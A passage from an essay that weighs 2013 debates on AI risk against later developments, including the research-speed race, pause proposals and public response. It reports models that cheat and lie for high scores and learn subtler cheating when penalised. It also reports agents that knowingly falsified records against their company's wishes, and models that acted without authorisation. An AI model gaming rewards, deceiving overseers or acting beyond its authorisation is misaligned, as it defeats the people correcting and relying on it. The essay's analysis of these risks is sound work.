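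Their disagreement still depends on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Suppose that at the present pace AGI would take six years and the theory of safe AI would take twenty. If AI made capabilities research ten times faster, safety research would have to become more than 33 times faster for the theory to be ready first.

The evidence so far is indirect and mostly discouraging. Christiano thinks that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. This suggests that safety research is behind, but it doesn't show how much AI is speeding that research up. AI should help most where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof about when an agent can trust its successor. It may therefore be most useful for the type of research that MIRI largely stopped doing, although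 a proof checker can't determine whether a theorem addresses the right problem. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is looking for a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely.

Good tools also make a pause more valuable. In the example above, if developers stopped improving their models and the existing ones made safety research ten times faster, researchers would finish the theory in two years instead of twenty. MIRI's draft treaty seems to allow this, since it would preserve access to current AI. Karnofsky's plan to wait for tools and MIRI's plan to halt development could therefore work together, provided researchers can trust the tools' output. Yudkowsky had doubted that they could, and models that produce deceptive answers to get high scores give that doubt some support.

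Yudkowsky also correctly expected that advanced tools would not stay tools, and AI agents are now common. He had imagined a planner that hid a small AI in the plans for a protein factory, but agents spread more because companies found them useful and built them openly than because of any deception by AI.

The Hugging Face hack bears on another of the 2013 disputes. According to Trager, OpenAI's agents knew that the company would disapprove of what they were doing, and found a way to falsify the records. If so, they understood what the company wanted and acted against it anyway. This fits Steinhardt's view that an AI would learn what people want, and Yudkowsky's view that it could still pursue something else.

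The misbehaviour of real systems is also partly good news, because it has appeared while people can still switch them off. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI that wanted smiles gave no warning in its trials. Goertzel and Agar expected such early warnings. Agar also expected the makers to correct the faults, which has proved harder. Christiano reports that when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. If that is typical, correcting the visible faults could gradually produce the well-behaved but untrustworthy AI that Yudkowsky described.

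Karnofsky predicted how people would respond more accurately than Yudkowsky did. He thought it would not be very hard to get powerful people to take the danger seriously, and MIRI's leaders were surprised by how reasonably the public and politicians responded in 2023. People inside AI companies are worried too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hubinger, who published the overview of alignment proposals at MIRI in 2020 and now works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarised Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, as telling readers that the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure it was under.

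The largest claims of 2013 remain untested. Nobody has seen one AI suddenly leave all the others behind, and nobody knows whether developers will get a second try after the first very serious failure. Karnofsky's hope that developers would hold back until everybody was ready has been tested only on a small scale. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation (Fortune, 2026). The same article reported that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.
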